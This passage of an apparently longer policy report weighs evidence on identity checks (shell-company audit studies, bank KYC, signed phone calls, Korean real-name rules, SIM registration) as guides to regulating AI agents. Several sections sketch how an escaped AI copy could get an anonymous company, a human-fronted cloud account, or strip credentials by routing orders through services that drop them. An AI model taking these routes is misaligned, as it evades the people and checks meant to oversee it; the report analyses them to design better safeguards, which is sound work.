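| Mentions the rule and possible penalties | 7.6 percent | 15.9 percent | 49.6 percent |
| Offers to pay extra for confidentiality | 6.0 percent | 14.2 percent | 49.9 percent |
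| Basic, US providers only | 11.1 percent | 0.4 percent | 72.6 percent |
| Mentions the US tax authority, US providers only | 7.6 percent | 0.4 percent | 79.9 percent |

Signs of corruption deterred some providers from replying, but those that replied were no more careful. Signs of terrorism had a larger effect, though one provider still offered to set up such a customer's company anonymously for an extra $25. Reminding providers of the international rule made no significant difference, so ignorance of it probably wasn't the problem.

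Findley and colleagues conclude that customers can bribe a significant proportion of providers to break the rules. The evidence is mixed. When the customer offered extra money, fewer providers demanded certified ID, but fewer also offered a company without requiring any ID, although the second drop could be due to chance.

Mentioning the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, reduced offers of anonymous companies. More of the American providers didn't reply, but they didn't start asking for identification. If governments made shops liable for serving unidentified agents, some shops might likewise turn away any customer who looked unusual instead of checking who it was.

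A customer who keeps looking needs only one careless provider. Outside the US sample, 8.4 percent of all emails produced an offer without ID. If providers decide independently, somebody who emails 12 of them has about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one such offer, and emailing 50 raises the chance to about 99 percent. Sending 50 emails is tedious for a person but easy for an AI agent. The researchers didn't buy any companies, so some providers that made offers without ID might have asked for documents later.

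A second round in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement, although governments had tightened the rules since the first. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report that offers without ID rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of emails, while demands for certified ID fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. They warn that the two rounds covered different sets of providers, so the change may not be real.

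One popular reform was a public register of companies' real owners. Findley and colleagues point out that these registers didn't verify what people entered. The British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". The A-corp registry that Arbel and colleagues propose for AI-run companies would have the same problem unless somebody checked the owners' identities. The experiment is therefore a good guide to how a registry for agents could fail, and to how easily an escaped copy might obtain a company that conceals its identity.

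### Bank accounts

The copy would probably need a bank account next, because a shell company that can't pay for anything is of limited use. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, formed real shell companies and used them to ask internationally connected banks around the world for accounts. Some of the companies looked innocuous, while others suggested corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion. Under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, banks are supposed to examine risky customers more closely, but these banks were about as likely to offer an account to the risky companies as to the innocuous ones. They were also about as likely to identify the owners properly.

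The amount of money on offer made little difference either, so the banks weren't simply greedy. Findley and colleagues suggest that banks follow fixed routines whoever the customer is. Marcus Pleyer, then president of FATF, complained in 2021 that most banks and companies took a "tick-box approach", filling in forms correctly without looking at the real risks. Automated checks on AI agents might do better, because software can apply a risk rule to every customer in the same way, but somebody would still have to choose sensible rules.

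Estimates of what KYC and related rules achieve are harder to trust. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering* (2020), calculated that these rules affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances, and that businesses spend more than a hundred times as much on compliance as authorities recover from criminals. But nobody knows how much criminal money there is, so the first figure rests on a guess. The second leaves out crimes prevented because criminals had nowhere to put the money, and investigations that succeeded because a bank knew whose account it was. These benefits could be large, but nobody has measured them well enough to show that the rules are worth their cost.

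### Signed phone calls

American phone companies work under the rules most like those proposed for AI agents. Robocalls are automated calls that play a recorded message to huge numbers of people, and the callers often display a false number. Since 2021 most large phone companies have had to sign calls using a system called STIR/SHAKEN. When Dana Reyes calls a shop, her phone company adds a digital signature to the call, and the shop's phone company checks it. The signature includes a grade of A, B or C, called an attestation, which shows how much her phone company knows about her and her right to use the number.

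The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains that phone companies must also refuse calls from providers not listed in the agency's Robocall Mitigation Database. Listed providers must describe how they will prevent illegal calls. The database had 10,872 providers in April 2026, and the FCC acknowledges that many bad ones remain in business.

Many phone calls still arrive without a signature. TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls and blocking robocalls, publishes monthly figures from hundreds of phone companies that use its products. The share of calls that arrived signed rose from 42.7 percent in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from March 2026* to 54.8 percent, the highest so far, in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*.

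The average combines very different rates for large and small carriers. TNS, which also sells robocall protection, found that 85 percent of traffic between the largest American carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5 percent between smaller ones. One reason is that a call loses its signature when it passes through an older phone network that doesn't use internet technology. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* raises the suspicion that some providers deliberately send calls through these networks to hide that they signed them. An AI agent could do something similar by passing its order to a service that doesn't forward credentials.

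Signatures do carry some information about which calls are unwanted. TransNexus's figures for August 2026 show fewer robocalls at the higher grades:

| Attestation | What the phone company claims | Share of calls arriving | Robocalls among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and the customer may use this number | 33.8 percent | 1.6 percent |
| B | It knows the customer but not whether the customer may use this number | 5.7 percent | 3.8 percent |
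| C | It knows only where the call entered its network | 8.0 percent | 7.8 percent |

A call with a C was about five times as likely to be a robocall as a call with an A. But A was by far the most common grade, so multiplying the last two columns suggests that about two in five of these signed robocalls had an A, the best grade. This is a rough estimate, because the three shares add up to 47.5 percent and TransNexus doesn't explain why its total for signed calls is higher. It also doesn't report what share of all robocalls were signed.

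The grades matter most for providers that sign many robocalls, and they are least reliable there. Among the ten providers with the highest share of robocalls in their signed traffic, 71 percent of signed calls had an A in August. According to a filing that the FCC cites, the figure for the ten worst providers had earlier been 89.4 percent. These providers grade their own customers and earn more when those customers make more calls. A company that issues credentials to AI agents would have the same conflict of interest if it charged for each agent or each purchase.

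Signing hasn't ended unwanted calls. The United States had 29.6 billion of them in 2025, 15.6 percent more than the year before, according to ScamVerify, a service that tracks scam numbers. But there might have been even more without signing. Signatures also help investigators trace a call to the provider that let it onto the phone network.

Tracing illegal calls is useful only if someone acts on the results. In one company's sample of these calls, 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent, so refusing calls from a small number of providers might stop most illegal calls. STI-GA, the industry body that governs call signing, can take away a provider's right to sign. Many providers lost that right in 2025 and many gained it, as a result of FCC enforcement and other orders (STI-GA, 2026). But a provider that loses the right may set up a new business to regain it, which the FCC wants to deter. The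 problem of cheap pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick described therefore exists even among phone companies, which cost much more to set up than an AI agent.

In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter rules that would require phone companies to refuse unsigned calls that reach them over internet-based networks. They would also have to check the address, finances and owners (anyone with at least 10 percent) of each provider that sends them calls. These rules would be a good test of Brin's idea, although phone companies have an advantage over shops because they all connect to one network with one signing system, while AI agents can choose among many markets and several competing kinds of credential.

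### Real names for comments and SIM cards

South Korea tried to reduce abuse by making people verify their identities before posting online. The rule covered political websites from 2003, websites with more than 300,000 viewers from 2007 and those with more than 100,000 from 2008, according to Poynter (2012). Supporters hoped that people would stop spreading lies and insults if the authorities could find them.

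A study by the country's communications regulator found that the rule cut malicious comments by only 0.9 percent, Poynter reported. On some message boards, abuse became less common in replies but not in original posts. People also posted less overall, including people who had done nothing wrong. *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy on Internet* found that the number of comments on Daum, a leading Korean website, clearly fell in the short term.

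People could avoid South Korea's real-name rule by moving to a website too small for it to cover. Han and Kim (2011) studied this option, along with self-censorship, in *인터넷실명제와 우회로의 선택*. Hackers also attacked Korean websites, presumably to steal the identities that users had provided. A thief could then post in a victim's name, so the rule created demand for stolen identities while also leading websites to store many identities in one place.

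In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down. The judges said it discouraged dissent because people feared punishment, according to *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012). A separate rule for election periods lasted until January 2021, when the court found in *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021) that it violated press freedom and people's rights to speak anonymously and control their personal information.

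The Korean rule is a weaker comparison for AI agents than signed calls are. It applied to people and aimed to change what they wrote, not to stop anyone from buying things. Someone who insults a stranger in anger may not think about getting caught, while a system that plans a fraud probably would. The loss of honest comments is more relevant, since people may also stop using agents for sensitive purchases if they have to identify themselves first.

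Many governments also require identification to buy a prepaid SIM card. GSMA's *Mandatory ‘real name’ registration by prepaid SIM card users* counted around 90 countries with such a rule. The GSMA represents mobile operators, which have a reason to dislike registration because they have to carry it out. Its 2016 report, *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards*, found no empirical evidence that registration directly reduces crime. ENACT (2020) reached the same conclusion in an article on Tanzania, where the law requires fingerprints or other biometric data.

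A lack of evidence doesn't show that the rules have no effect. Governments often adopt them when crime is already rising, so simply comparing crime before and after is misleading. Mexico is the best-known failure. It introduced SIM registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after an assessment concluded that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it targeted, according to the GSMA report quoted in Statewatch's *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration*. Cerillion's *From anonymity to accountability* adds that extortion rose by 40 percent in those years, but it could have risen for other reasons.

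A criminal can get around SIM registration by paying somebody else to buy the card, or by buying a stolen or falsely registered one. Meanwhile, the rule can leave honest people without papers unable to have a phone. Privacy International's *SIM card registration* reports that in some countries the poorest people often can't buy or register a SIM because they lack identification, and that undocumented migrants can have the same difficulty.

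Registering a SIM is fairly similar to opening an account at a cloud company, because in both cases the seller checks a person once and somebody else can then use what that person bought. An escaped copy that gets a person to open an account for it would be like the extortionist with a borrowed SIM. The copy's arrangement might be harder to keep up, since cloud bills are much larger than the price of a SIM and the cloud company can keep watching how the customer uses the account.

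### What made a check work

The shell-company experiment found that the checks worked in some places. On average, a customer had to approach about 8 providers in rich OECD countries before one offered a company without any ID, compared with 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. None of the providers the researchers approached in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer. Providers in poorer countries did better than those in rich ones, so the cost of checking is probably not the main obstacle.

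Findley and colleagues recommend that governments license providers, require them to collect identification, and audit them to make sure they do. Several countries that regulated providers had nearly perfect records. The United States didn't license them, and 41.5 percent of the American providers that replied asked for no documents, compared with 16.5 percent in the international sample.

This comparison between countries isn't an experiment, so licensing may not explain the whole difference. Larger countries were also putting pressure on tax havens, and could harm their financial industries. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) found that firms in tax havens reacted when an email mentioned international law, although firms in general did not. The tax-haven firms may have expected somebody to enforce it.

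Strict laws are not enough by themselves. Findley and colleagues found that differences in countries' regulations accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in their providers' behaviour. Enforcement could explain part of the rest.

A government could test the sellers that deal with AI agents much as the researchers tested company providers. It could send decoy agents without credentials to try to rent computers, then fine the companies that served them. If a careless cloud company accepted half of the decoys, four tests a year would have about a 94 percent chance of catching it at least once. The tests would also take little of honest companies' time, since Findley and colleagues estimate that providers spent only three to five minutes answering each email.

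The size of the fine matters as much as the test. Phone companies have had plenty of evidence about which providers send them illegal calls, because investigators trace the calls and tell them. Some companies kept accepting the calls anyway because they were paid for the traffic. The duty that Arbel and colleagues would place on those who do business with AI agents could fail in the same way if the fines were too small.

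Testing and fines make sellers ask for identification but don't make false identification expensive. The researchers never sent anyone a passport, so even the perfect records in Jersey and the Cayman Islands don't show that providers there would have recognised a forged one or a human front. A mobile phone shop can check every customer's papers carefully and still sell a SIM to someone buying it for an extortionist. As in the earlier model of evasion, stricter checks hinder a hidden system only until it becomes cheaper to pay somebody with genuine papers.

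A check also burdens honest people less when fewer of them have to go through it. The FCC argues that phone companies can check one another more strictly than they check their customers, because the United States has fewer than 11,000 registered providers but 471 million phone connections. A government that wanted to identify AI agents could similarly start by checking the companies that issue credentials and those that rent out large amounts of computing power. A strict check on those companies would not burden Reyes when her agent buys a laptop.
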